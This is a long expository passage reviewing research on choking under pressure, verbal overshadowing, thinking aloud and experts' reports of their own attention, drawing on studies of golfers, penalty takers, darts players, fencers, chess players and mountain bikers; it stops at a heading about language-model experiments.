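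An earlier analysis, *Performance Under Pressure in the NBA* (Cao, Price and Stone, 2011), found that players' free-throw shooting was 5 to 10 percentage points worse than normal in the final seconds of very close games. The effect was larger among poor free-throw shooters and after a player had missed the first of two shots. It was absent when the scores were tied in the last 15 seconds, even though much depends on those shots too. Missing a free throw in a tied game does not put the player's team behind, so fear of losing may matter more than the stakes themselves.

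Studies of professional golf give that idea mixed support. Hickman and Metz (2015), in *The impact of pressure on performance*, found that players were less likely to make a putt on the last hole of a tournament when more money depended on it. But Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, found in more than 2.5 million putts that players made putts for par, the standard score for a hole, about 2 percentage points more often than similar putts to beat par. Trying to avoid a score over par seems to have made them more accurate.

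*Performance under pressure in skill tasks* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2020) covers 23,192 darts throws by 83 professionals and reports no choking. Nearly all of the players threw better under pressure. *Incentives, performance and choking in darts* (Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues, 2020) draws on 29,381 matches and includes weaker players. Amateurs and young players got considerably worse at decisive moments, while professionals seemed less susceptible to choking.

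Jordet and Hartman (2008) watched 359 football penalties from 36 shootouts in major tournaments. Players scored about 92% of the time when a goal would win the shootout, but only about 60% when a miss would lose it. When a miss would lose it, they were also more likely to look away from the goalkeeper and hurry their preparation. They seem to have been trying to get the kick over with more than paying careful attention to the kicking leg.

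The gap of about 30 points probably overstates the effect of pressure. Teams about to win have usually been kicking better than teams about to lose, so the two groups of players may differ in ability. There are also few kicks of each type, and small samples have misled research on shootouts before. In 129 shootouts, the team that kicked first won 60.5% of the time, which some economists attributed to the pressure of having to catch up. In a later sample of 540, the figure was 53.3%, which is within the range of chance.

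Baumeister and Steinhilber reported in 1984 that home teams in baseball and basketball championships tended to lose the deciding game, perhaps because the crowd's support made them self-conscious. When other psychologists added later seasons of baseball, the pattern disappeared. Dohmen (2008), in *Do professionals choke under pressure?*, examined 3,619 penalties from the German Bundesliga and found that players missed the goal altogether more often at home than away. This result is easier to interpret because one player takes the kick, but it concerns a friendly crowd rather than high stakes.

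Selection affects all of these records. People who fall apart under pressure are less likely to become professionals, so professionals should choke less than equally practised people in general. This may be why amateurs and professionals differ in darts. Selection also happens within a match. A coach picks the penalty takers, and late in a close basketball game, players often choose to foul poor shooters, who then take the free throws. Good analyses compare each player with her own record, but this does not remove every bias. Suppose that a golfer normally holes half of her putts of a certain length, but leads a tournament because she has been lucky and holed 60% of them for three days. If she holes 50% in the final round, she will seem to have choked, even though she putted as well as she normally does.

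Both laboratory experiments and competition records show that pressure often makes people perform worse, usually by a modest amount, though many people are unaffected or even improve. The findings differ on who gets worse. In Beilock and Carr's experiments, practice made people vulnerable to pressure. In darts, the most practised players are the least vulnerable, while in Toma's college data the future professionals do worst. An advocate of explicit monitoring theory could say that professional darts players have become used to being watched through years of practice in front of crowds and cameras, like the novices who putted on camera. That may be true, but the theory would also have fit the results if the professionals had choked. The competition records include no measure of what the players attended to, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

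Yu recounts two shots by the American rifle shooter Matthew Emmons that illustrate how little a score reveals about what went wrong. At the 2004 Olympics, Emmons needed one more good shot for the gold medal but hit the bull's-eye of the wrong target. In 2008, he was again one shot from gold and needed a 6.7, but he scored 4.4 on the right target. Both count as choking, but in 2004 he aimed and fired perfectly and was mistaken about which target was his.

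## Experiments in which people describe or deliberate before they act

In the experiments on attention, golfers paid attention to their movements while they putted. In other experiments, people first describe a memory or a skill in words and then use it. If describing it alone makes them perform worse, the harm cannot come from doing two things at once. The first of these studies tested memory for a face, and later ones tested golf putting.

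### Describing a bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while the other half did something else. Everyone then tried to pick him out from photographs of eight men. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) reports that 64% of those who had not described him succeeded, compared with 38% of those who had. Most later accounts put the drop at 25 percentage points.

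Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. The effect surprised psychologists because going over something usually helps people remember it, and worried them because police routinely ask witnesses for descriptions. But later studies found smaller effects, averaging about 12 points in a 2001 meta-analysis. The published studies also contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some negative results went unpublished.

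Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which all registered their plans in advance. Schooler supplied the original video and line-up and checked the procedure, but neither he nor the editors noticed that two steps were in the wrong order. People described the robber straight after the video and then did a 20-minute crossword, when the crossword should have come first. One laboratory spotted the error. Before anyone had analysed the results, the editors and Schooler decided to rerun the experiment in the right order, and 22 of the laboratories took part.

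The mistake made it possible to compare two timings. When people described the robber at once and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, describing him lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). When they waited 20 minutes, described him and went straight to the line-up, the drop was 16 points (12 to 20), and all 22 laboratories found one.

In the first version, no laboratory found a reliable effect by itself. This is unsurprising, because if describing the robber lowers success from 54% to 50%, an experiment needs about 2,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a drop from 54% to 38%, about 150 in each group are enough. Rolf Zwaan, whose laboratory was one of the 31, had doubted that the effect would appear and reported that his laboratory did not find it. A reader then pointed out that his result, a difference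 of 5 percentage points, was almost exactly the average.

In the second version, people waited longer before describing the robber and saw the line-up sooner afterwards, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which delay matters. If the harm depends on describing a face just before the line-up, police have little reason to worry, since they seldom hold a line-up minutes after taking a description. If it depends on waiting before giving the description, most witnesses are at risk.

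Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, accepts that small early studies can exaggerate an effect by chance, which would explain why the effect fell from 25 points to 16. But he has seen so many of his own effects shrink that he still suspects something else is going on. Chance seems a sufficient explanation. In the 1990 experiment that used the same order as the mistaken replication, the drop was 22 points, but the confidence interval ran from less than 1 point to 44.

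### Worse memory or more caution

The robber was present in all these line-ups. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes point out in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups* that this leaves two explanations open. People who describe a face may remember it less well, or they may remember it just as well but be less willing to choose anyone. Mickes and Wixted argue in *Implications of Verbal Overshadowing* that researchers can tell the two apart only by also testing people on line-ups in which an innocent suspect takes the robber's place.

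The standard model of recognition shows why. Suppose that a witness sees one photograph and says "that's him" if the face feels familiar enough. Familiarity varies from occasion to occasion along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve has its centre at 0 for an innocent man and at d for the robber, so d measures how well she can tell them apart. She picks the man if his familiarity exceeds a threshold c, so a more cautious witness has a higher c. Then

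P(she picks the robber) = Φ(d − c)

P(she picks an innocent man) = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. The table uses the success rates from 1990 and an invented rate of 20% for picking an innocent man.

| | d | c | Picks the robber | Picks an innocent man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 1.20 | 0.84 | 64% | 20% |
| Description weakens her memory | 0.54 | 0.84 | 38% | 20% |
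| Description makes her cautious | 1.20 | 1.51 | 38% | 7% |

An experiment that shows people only the robber, never an innocent suspect, can't distinguish weakened memory from extra caution (the last two rows), though they have opposite implications for a court. If half of all suspects are guilty, a suspect picked by a witness who gave no description is about three times as likely to be guilty as innocent. The ratio falls to about two if giving a description weakens memory, and rises to almost six if it makes witnesses more cautious. In that case, a witness who gave a description and still picks someone deserves more trust than one who gave none.

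The errors in the replications suggest that describing the robber made people more cautious about picking someone. Among the people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were less likely to pick the wrong man, by 12 percentage points in the first version and 15 in the second, and more likely to say that he wasn't there. In a later experiment in which each witness saw two line-ups, people who had given a description also became more cautious.

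But caution does not explain the whole effect. Schooler notes that one of the 1990 experiments removed the "not present" option, so everyone had to pick a face, and describing the face still made people worse at recognizing it. A cautious witness with an intact memory would have done as well as the others. That experiment was small and used photographs instead of a video, so it is only modest evidence that descriptions also affect memory.

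### How a description could damage a memory

One explanation, recoding, is that the description becomes a second, poorer memory that competes with the memory of the face. A witness who writes that the robber had thin lips may later reject the right man because his lips look normal. In support of this, people recognise a face more accurately if the experimenter warns them to describe only details they are sure of.

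Other findings are hard to explain this way. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, note that how accurately people describe a face is often only weakly related to how well they recognise it later. People also become worse at recognising a face after describing a different face, or even a car, although a description of a car can't contain mistakes about the face.

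Schooler therefore proposed that describing a face changes how people look at the line-up. People normally recognise a face from the arrangement of its parts, but words are better suited to single features, such as eye colour or nose size. After five minutes of listing features, a witness may go on comparing the photographs feature by feature. This habit should fade with time, which would explain why the harm was so small when a crossword separated the description from the line-up. A temporary increase in caution could fade too, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

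### Tasters, mushroom pickers and fencers

Describing something harms some people's memory of it more than others'. In 1996, Joseph Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, then either describe it or do something else, and then try to recognise it among others. Describing the wine made regular drinkers worse at recognising it but made no reliable difference to novices or trained connoisseurs.

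Melcher and Schooler propose that description does harm when people can perceive more than they can say. Novices can neither taste much nor say much, regular drinkers have learned to taste differences but not to name them, and connoisseurs have learned both. A further experiment tested this by training some people to sort photographs of mushrooms quickly and giving others a lecture about the parts of a mushroom and what to look for. Describing a mushroom then harmed recognition in those who had practised sorting, and helped those who had learned the vocabulary from the lecture.

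Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues found a similar pattern with fencing. They showed 92 people fencing sequences on video, each about three seconds long and repeated four times. After each sequence, half the participants spent five minutes describing it, and the rest searched for hidden words. Everyone then tried to recognise the sequence among four similar ones.

| Correctly recognised | Without describing | After describing |
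|---|---|---|
| Had never fenced | 70% | 90% |
| Fenced for recreation | 93% | 81% |
| Instructors and top-level fencers | 97% | 96% |

Describing the movements did the most harm to people of intermediate skill, and those unaffected included fencing instructors, whose job requires them to describe such movements. This pattern fits poorly with the view that describing a movement always does more harm as skill increases. However, the experts scored so close to perfect that the test might have missed a small effect on them.

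### Golfers who describe their putting

People describing a face, a wine or a film of two fencers are describing something outside themselves. If they do it badly, they lack words for something they perceived, which is different from not knowing how their own actions come about. Flegal and Anderson's experiment, in which golfers described what they themselves had just done, comes closest to testing people's knowledge of their own actions.

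Forty of the 80 golfers had played for about six years and reported an average score of 54.6 over nine holes. The other 40 had played for almost nine years and reported an average of 42.5. Par for nine holes is usually about 36, so even the better group were decent club players, not experts. Each golfer putted until three putts in a row were on target. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they had putted, while the others rated how pleasant some unrelated words were. Then everyone putted again until they had three in a row on target.

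The better golfers who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had rated words, and did no better than the weaker golfers. Describing made no reliable difference to the weaker golfers and if anything helped them slightly. How much the golfers wrote and what kind of thing they wrote about did not seem to explain the difference between the two groups.

"Twice as many putts" sounds like half the skill, but the scoring exaggerates the change. If a golfer is on target with probability p each time, the average number of putts she needs for three in a row is

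1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

At p = 0.5 this comes to 14 putts, and at p = 0.38 it comes to 28, so a fall in accuracy from 50% to 38% would double the average count. Luck also matters a great deal. At 50% accuracy the standard deviation is about 12 putts, and each group had only 20 golfers.

Flegal and Anderson offer several explanations. The brain systems for declarative and procedural memory may compete, so that five minutes of intense recall temporarily suppresses procedural memory. If so, describing a putt should also harm other skills the golfer has recently practised, just as describing a car can harm memory for a face. Alternatively, describing the stroke may split it into parts, as Masters proposed for choking. Or it may leave the golfer paying more attention to the parts she has just described. The experiment would then be further evidence that attending to a movement disrupts it, except that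 the instruction came five minutes before the movement.

They also suggest that teaching a skill may make teachers worse at it, since they have to keep describing what they do. That claim goes well beyond what a single five-minute exercise can show. Teachers also get much more practice at describing the skill than these golfers had, and Melcher and Schooler's explanation implies that such practice should protect them from this harm.

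A later experiment with similar methods tested 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned far from the hole and missed often, which encourages people to try out rules for putting. The other half started very close to the hole and rarely missed, so they had less reason to form rules. After 160 putts, half of each group wrote about their putting for three minutes and the rest did word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 cm.

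Describing had a clearer effect on people who had often missed than on those who had rarely missed. Without describing, the people who had often missed went from 24.8 successful putts in their last practice block to 30.5 in the test, which was from a shorter distance. After describing, they went only from 26.3 to 28.8. If describing harmed unstated skill, the people who had rarely missed should have suffered most. The experimenters concluded that describing disturbs declarative knowledge but not procedural knowledge.

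This conclusion is stronger than the data support. When the experimenters compared the two ways of learning directly, they found no reliable difference in how much describing harmed putting, and the harm across all 80 people could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The people who described their putting also began with a slightly higher score, so they had less room to improve. The experiment is weak evidence that describing can harm beginners too. It did not test golfers of the kind Flegal and Anderson studied, so their main result still lacks a direct replication.

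### Grammars that people learn without stating them

Before the work on faces, psychologists had studied people who learn rules without being able to state them. In 1967 Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters produced by an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters can follow which. In a simple grammar, every string might start with M, continue with any number of Ts, and end with V or VX, so MTTV and MVX would be grammatical but MXT would not. Reber's grammar was more complicated, and he did not tell people that the strings followed rules until after they had memorised them. When he then asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical, they did much better than chance but could not adequately explain the rules.

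In 1976 Reber reported that people who knew from the start that there were rules, and tried to find them, learned less than people who just memorised the examples. They seem to have settled on wrong rules and applied them. Other researchers have since not found this harm, and looking for the rules can help when they are easy to see.

Researchers also dispute how much people fail to know here. Don Dulany and colleagues (1984) asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks accounted for their decisions quite well. People may learn that certain pairs or groups of letters are common and judge new strings by those, without learning the grammar. They would then be unable to state the grammar because they had never learned it, but they could point to what they used. Unlike a description of a face, such a report is about the person's own workings, namely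 the basis of her judgement. Researchers have since tested language models on the grammar and face tasks.

### Thinking aloud

People can also talk about their thoughts while they have them. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best, compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* (Whitehead, Taylor and Polman, 2015) reports that, in this meta-analysis, people who simply said what they were thinking performed as well as silent ones, and people who also had to explain their thoughts performed better.

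Most of those tasks were intellectual, so Whitehead and colleagues tried the same thing with putting. They tested 30 skilled young golfers with an average handicap of 5.3 and 30 novices. Each golfer took 30 putts from three metres in one of three conditions.

| Average putts holed out of 30 | Silent | Saying their thoughts | Also explaining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled golfers | 9.4 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
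| Novices | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The golfers who talked holed more putts at both levels of skill. Each group had ten people, so the advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the skilled golfers who explained themselves showed no sign of the harm that the experimenters had predicted. The golfers talked only before and after each putt, so the experiment doesn't show that a golfer can describe her movements during the stroke without putting worse.

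The experiment resembles Flegal and Anderson's in that people put their performance into words between putts, but the results conflict. The conflict may come from what the golfers talked about. Skilled golfers who had to explain their thoughts each made about 15 remarks on planning and 16 on how a putt had gone, but fewer than 3 on technique. Novices in the same condition made about 9 on technique. By contrast, Flegal and Anderson's golfers had to recall every detail of how they had performed, whether or not they would normally have thought about it.

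Another study of golfers thinking aloud, *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, found that more-skilled golfers reported more thoughts than less-skilled ones, and that both groups reported more on harder putts. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many thoughts they reported about the mechanics of the stroke. This fits poorly with the idea that skill means having less to think about. Skilled golfers may need less thought for the stroke and so have more attention for reading the green.

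Thinking aloud also picks up thoughts that people fail to report later. Whitehead and colleagues had experienced golfers explain their thoughts while playing six holes, then interviewed them 10 minutes, 24 hours and 48 hours afterwards. Only 38 to 41% of the influences on their decisions that the golfers reported matched between the two kinds of report. The comparison cannot show whether the interviews missed real influences or added plausible ones. But researchers who ask people about their thoughts afterwards will get different answers from those who ask at the time.

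### Chess players with time to think

Researchers can use chess to test whether deliberation improves decisions, because a computer can measure how good each move is. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players positions with a clearly best move. They compared the move each player first preferred with the one chosen after longer thought. Experts and weaker tournament players both chose better moves after deliberating, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

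The result counts against a general claim that thinking spoils expert performance. It is compatible with the results from putting, because deliberation can help a chess player in ways that it doesn't help a golfer. A chess player who calculates looks for replies she has missed, and she can discard a bad move before she plays it. A golfer who thinks about her wrists learns little about where the ball should go, and she still has to carry out the stroke.

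The chess player also does not need to know how she thinks. She deliberates about the position and may be unable to say why one move occurred to her before another. Even the golfers in Flegal and Anderson's experiment described only the steps of their performance, so the experiment did not test what they knew about their ability or their situation.

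## What experts say they attend to

Chess players choose better moves when they have time to deliberate, but strong players also do well with almost none. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such fast play showed what expertise is. He and his brother Stuart had Julio Kaplan, an International Master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers concluded that he could see what to do without analysing the position. This was an informal test of one player, who might have played even better without the numbers. But Dreyfus's account of skill started a long argument, in which both sides appeal to what experts say about their own performance.

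### The expert who does not think

The Dreyfus brothers' book *Mind over Machine* (1986) divides the path to expertise into five stages. One of their examples is learning to drive.

1. A *novice* follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. An *advanced beginner* also responds to signs that are hard to define, such as the sound of a straining engine.
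3. A *competent* driver knows too many rules and signs to deal with them all at once. She picks a goal, such as getting somewhere quickly, and attends to what matters for it. Because she chose the plan, she feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. A *proficient* driver feels, as she nears a bend in the rain, that she is going too fast. She then decides whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator.
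5. An *expert* driver feels that she is going too fast, and her foot eases off without any decision.

*In praise of conscious awareness* (Toner and Moran, 2014) quotes Dreyfus as writing that when an expert acts, "what must be done, simply is done". In Anderson's theory, practice turns facts into compiled rules. Dreyfus went further and thought experts no longer used rules at all, even unconsciously. He accepted that experts deliberate when they have time or when something seems wrong, but he saw no need for it while things are going well.

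The stages fit driving well, but driving on familiar roads presents much the same problems every day. Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, doubt that any single series of stages could fit skills as different as high jumping and competition bouldering. High jumpers face the same task every time, and nearly all of them have used the same technique since the late 1960s. In bouldering, organisers build new problems for each event and give climbers four minutes to inspect the wall and work out a strategy. Climbers found six ways to solve one problem at the 2021 World Championships. They often describe their sport as highly intellectual, which high jumpers seldom say about theirs.

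### Three replies to Dreyfus

Dreyfus's favourite example of thinking interfering with skill was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to miss easy throws to first base. He could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think. Dreyfus suggested that Knoblauch had stepped back from his absorption in the game and could not regain it.

The philosopher John McDowell replied to Dreyfus that Knoblauch's trouble when he thought about the mechanics of throwing doesn't show that his mind played no part when he threw well. Even then, he was throwing to first base intentionally and could have said so. McDowell holds that people's concepts shape what they do even when they are not reflecting on it. A person who catches a frisbee without stopping to think still knows that she is catching a frisbee, and can say why if asked.

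Dreyfus answered that a player who stops to give a reason is no longer absorbed in the game, so her answer cannot show what was in her mind before the question. This seems right about any reason she has to work out, but it is less convincing as an argument that she didn't know what she was doing. A player who has just thrown to first base doesn't usually have to work out that she was doing so. McDowell therefore credits experts with some knowledge of what they are doing, but not of how they do it.

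Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, goes further in *Thought in Action* (2016), arguing that experts can and often do perform at their best while consciously thinking about what they are doing. In a summary of her case, she draws on Anders Ericsson's theory that performers stop improving once a skill becomes automatic. Most people, for example, tie their shoes no better than they did years ago because they no longer try to tie them faster or more neatly. In his account, experts keep improving because they continue to practise deliberately and analytically.

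Montero reserves the word "expert" for people who practise like this. That makes her view hard to test on, say, a golfer who has played well for twenty years without analysing her swing, since Montero might not count the golfer as an expert. Her view can still be tested on people who fit the definition, because they could analyse their movements in practice and forget about them when they perform.

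In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer dispute a different part of Dreyfus's account. They distinguish skill from motor acuity, the precision with which someone carries out an action she has selected. A tennis player's strokes may become more precise without her learning any facts. But she also has to select the right stroke, and Stanley and Krakauer hold that this depends on knowledge of facts. Their main evidence is that the amnesic patient H.M. improved at mirror drawing but had to be given the instructions again each time.

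van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that this argument starts by treating knowledge and skill as separate things and then puts one above the other. They would prefer a theory with no such ranking. There is also a gap between Stanley and Krakauer's claim and Montero's. A tennis player may rely on the fact that her opponent has a weak backhand without thinking about it during the rally. So Dreyfus could be wrong about whether experts use facts and still right that they need not think about them.

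### Surveys and interviews

Many professionals report thinking about their movements. Toner and Moran cite interviews with 113 golfers on the European tour, 70% of whom used at least one "swing thought", a word or phrase kept in mind during the stroke. This counts against the view that experts swing with empty minds. But a golfer who thinks "smooth" is not checking her wrists, and the word may even keep her from doing so. A supporter of explicit monitoring theory could accept such thoughts as long as they concern the swing as a whole.

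Dancers and track athletes more often mention the body. Fairbrother, Post and Whalen (2016), in *Self-Reported Responses to Player Profile Questions*, cite a survey of 58 professional dancers. About 36% said they focused on their bodies while performing, 28% on something external, and 36% on both. Porter, Wu and Partridge (2010), in *Focus of attention and verbal instructions*, asked athletes at the American track and field championships what they attended to when competing, and 69% reported an internal focus.

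The athletes may have been doing what their coaches told them. According to Coker, who studies motor learning, the same survey found that 84.6% of coaches gave instructions about movements of the body or limbs. The survey may also have been very small, because these percentages match 9 and 11 people out of 13. If there were only 13 athletes, the true share of athletes who focus internally could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

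Fairbrother and colleagues' study shows how much the answers depend on the question. They analysed profiles that 83 of the best American horseshoe pitchers had filled in for their national association. The 43 men all ranked in the top 181 of more than 7,000, and the 40 women in the top 240 of more than 3,000. Of the 80 players who answered a question about their focus point when pitching, 77 named something outside the body, usually the stake or a part of it, and only 5 mentioned their own movements.

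The next question was whether they had any particular thoughts while pitching. The 78 who answered listed 117 thoughts, and the largest group, 45, concerned technique, such as keeping the shoulders square or following through. Others concerned concentration, winning or staying calm, and one player wrote "I sing". Many of these players therefore seem to monitor their bodies, although their answers to the first question alone would suggest that they closely follow Wulf's advice to focus on the effect of a movement.

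The two sets of answers are compatible if a player looks at the stake while thinking about her shoulders, or thinks about her shoulders first and the stake later. The players may have taken "focus point" to mean where they looked, and the profiles don't show when they had each thought. They have up to 30 seconds to pitch two shoes, which is plenty of time to think about both.

Other researchers have asked experts about particular moments. They filmed elite golfers during an hour of winter training and later during a full round of a professional competition. Within two hours of each, they showed the golfers the film and asked what had been on their minds. In training, the golfers attended more to their movements and how these felt, while in competition they attended more to where the ball should go, what they could see and their own state of mind. Asking the golfers about their focus in general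 would therefore have mixed together two different habits.

A similar study found that elite freeskiers, who spin in the air after a jump, could tell while airborne how fast they were rotating. They knew from this whether the trick would work without adjustment, and could then switch their attention to where they would land. Noticing the body's movement seems to be part of their skill.

Interviews with athletes who have choked also fit poorly with the idea that attention to movement causes choking. Christensen and colleagues describe three such studies in their review of theories of choking. In each, the athletes mainly blamed distraction, and few said that they had been attending to how they performed. Two of the studies found other contributing causes, such as unrealistically high expectations and a habit of using results to prove one's worth. Athletes who did well under pressure expected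 less of themselves and focused on the task.

In another small study, elite athletes kept diaries of what stressed them during games and how they coped. They often tried harder and concentrated more, and they rated this as more effective than other methods. Montero takes this as evidence that focusing on a performance can counter anxiety. It may be, but an athlete who wrote that she had concentrated harder could have been concentrating on the ball rather than on her movements.

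### Meshed control

In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose that conscious thought contributes to nearly all skilled action, alongside automatic processes. In their theory, called Mesh, thought mainly handles strategy and adjustments to the situation, while automatic processes mainly carry out the movements. Thought matters more as conditions get harder, which would explain why golfers putt well on a flat carpet while listening to tones, and why athletes in serious competition blame distraction when they choke.

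Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues give the most detailed illustration in *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control*. Kath Bicknell is a competitive mountain biker with more than 15 years' experience. In October 2014 she prepared for a race in Cairns, Australia, on a bike and a course that were both new to her. One obstacle was a steep, rocky stretch called Croc's Teeth.

1. Bicknell got off and looked for possible lines through the rocks. She chose one that went left and then cut back to the middle.
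2. She decided to ride slowly. She did not yet know how the bike would behave, and a crash could have injured her or damaged the bike before the race.
3. Her first attempt went wrong when she could not cut back from the left. She had left herself enough room to stop, so she put a foot down, walked back up and asked a friend for advice. She then aimed for a different point.
4. On her next attempt she attended partly to the rocks and partly to the bike. Within about seven metres, she learned that the brakes were strong, the suspension absorbed the bumps and the bike handled stably.
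5. She used this at once to ride the rest of the obstacle, and also changed her plans for the course. She could now ride more aggressively and look further ahead.
6. Once she knew the brakes, she stopped thinking about them. A day later she worked on riding the same rocks faster and in a smoother line.

| What the rider controls | Example | How conscious it is, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
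| Strategy for the race | Avoid a crash in practice | Conscious, and open to change as she learns more |
| Approach to an obstacle | Which line to take, and how fast | Conscious, before and during the ride |
| Handling of the bike | How hard to brake on this surface | Conscious while the bike is new or the ground is difficult, otherwise in the background |
| Details of the movement | How the muscles work together to keep her balanced | Mostly automatic and outside awareness |

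Christensen and colleagues argue that the third row cannot be fully automatic. The same pull on the brake lever has different effects on rock, sand and wet roots, and the effect also depends on the tyres and how the rider's weight is distributed. They accept that a nervous system with forward models can switch between learned responses when a familiar cue appears, but they doubt that this is flexible enough for a new bike on new ground. They think the rider also understands what affects what, and can bring at least part of that understanding to mind. For instance, if she is moving too slowly halfway down a slope, she can work out that she braked too cautiously at the top.

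A good rider's understanding also includes herself. She knows how close she is to losing control and which actions are still open to her. Bicknell also knew that she didn't yet know the bike well enough to race it, so she planned her first rides to learn about it. If Christensen and colleagues are right, people come to know their own abilities better as they become more skilled, even though they stop being aware of the details of their movements.

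The argument about braking shows that the rider must adapt quickly to new conditions, but not that she must do so consciously. People in Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment steered a tilted line accurately without noticing that they were correcting for the tilt. Changes of strategy are more convincing evidence of conscious thought. It is hard to see how Bicknell could have decided to ride slowly for the sake of a race two days later without thinking about it.

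### Rebuilding a technique, with and without a coach

Experts often have to examine their movements between performances, whatever they do while performing. Some people keep improving after they become experts, which Toner and Moran call continuous improvement. After winning eight medals at the Beijing Olympics, the swimmer Michael Phelps changed his freestyle stroke to try to sprint faster. Injury, fatigue and ageing also force athletes to change movements that once worked. Toner's reply to Stanley and Krakauer, *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport* (2014), supports their view that knowledge of facts matters for skill and extends it to athletes who are already experts.

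When an athlete's faulty technique has become automatic, more practice would only entrench it. Researchers working with javelin throwers and swimmers therefore had them attend to the difference between how the faulty and correct movements felt. The athletes took conscious control of the movement to repair it. Masters blames this same process for choking, but the athletes used it in training, where a few bad throws don't matter.

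Toner and Moran report that elite weightlifters also chose to adjust their movements during competition to keep their technique sound. They describe another study in which researchers watched an elite golfer, Line, train for five to eight hours a day over five days. She spent much of her practice noticing how her body felt and trying to bring it closer to how it should feel.

But athletes cannot always feel what is wrong. Christensen and Bicknell describe a case from their own field study, in which Bicknell taught Christensen to ride a mountain bike better. Christensen had ridden for years, but with a beginner's technique. He understood one of the basic techniques in the abstract and thought he was using it. Bicknell saw that he wasn't, and he could do it properly only after she corrected him.

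A coach can therefore know something about an athlete's movement that the athlete does not. She sees it from outside, can compare it with other people's, and has often seen the same fault before. A recording can provide some of the same information. Christensen and Bicknell give the example of an inexperienced guitarist who is pleased with a performance until he hears the recording and notices that he played too loudly and too much.

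Athletes also know things that their coaches don't. In *Harnessing the power of attention*, Davies, Owen and colleagues interviewed Craig Morris, an Olympic canoe slalom coach. He came to think that how a run looks is largely irrelevant if it is stable and it works. He learned this mostly from what athletes told him, including one who spoke up while he was reviewing a video of their run. The knowledge that keeps an expert improving may therefore be divided between two people.

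### How far to trust what experts say

Interviews and diaries cover things that experiments on putting leave out, such as long races, changing weather and a whole season of training. But people can be sincerely wrong about what guided them. Dreyfus thought that an expert who is asked for his rules goes back to thinking like a beginner and recites what he learned at school. The fielders who believed they watched for the top of the ball's flight made a similar mistake, although nobody had taught them that belief. A tour golfer's swing thought might also be left over from old lessons and do nothing for her swing.

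Defenders of automaticity also answer that experts may think about technique only before and after they act. Fairbrother and colleagues suggest this about the horseshoe pitchers, and advise players to turn their attention to the target before they throw. Defenders can also answer that experts may perform well despite their thoughts. The interviews with tour golfers do not show whether the 70% with swing thoughts would have scored better without them.

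Critics reply that timing cannot explain everything. A freeskier who checks her rotation in mid-air is already performing the trick, and a mountain biker has no pause between planning and riding. In one experiment, skilled horseshoe pitchers responded faster to a signal at the end of the backswing than at the start or end of the throw, which suggests that they had attention to spare in the middle of even a short throw.

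Critics also say that the experiments asked experts to attend to the wrong things. Fairbrother and colleagues describe an experiment in which skilled basketball players shot free throws better with a familiar focus than with an unfamiliar one. Whether the focus was internal or external made no difference. Montero cites another experiment, in which expert shooters performed as well when monitoring their trigger fingers as when attending to something unrelated. However, Wulf found that expert acrobats balanced worse when told to focus internally or externally than when given neither instruction. She concluded that both instructions disrupted automatic control, but both may also have been unfamiliar.

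Imperfect memory weakens the evidence on both sides. If experts quickly forget what they attended to, as Beilock and Carr's golfers seemed to, a golfer who reports no thoughts may have had some, and one who reports several may be describing what she usually thinks. The mountain bikers, Christensen and Bicknell, were also testing their own theory. They acknowledge that their theoretical interests shaped what they experienced, and call their evidence exploratory.

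Experts' reports are most convincing when they describe decisions that other people can check. At the 2013 world championships, the downhill rider Jared Graves raised the pressure in both tyres by 1 psi after a practice run because they had squirmed at high speed, and he went on to win the bronze medal. Rebecca Henderson recalled working out from her rivals' positions during a race that she had to finish fourth to win the season's title. She rode down through rocks with a flat rear tyre and finished fourth. Riders who publish such accounts have usually done well, and the accounts do not prove that these decisions produced the results. But Graves plainly knew how his bike was behaving, and Henderson knew what she needed from the race.

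Even the same person's reports are less reliable when they are about movements. On an earlier ride with Bicknell, Wayne Christensen lost speed on a rocky climb, realised that he could do nothing to keep going, and put his foot down before he fell. He was probably right, since he could not balance on a stopped bike as Bicknell was doing behind him. But he was wrong about his own movements when he thought he already used a technique that she later taught him.

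## Experiments on language models that reason in words

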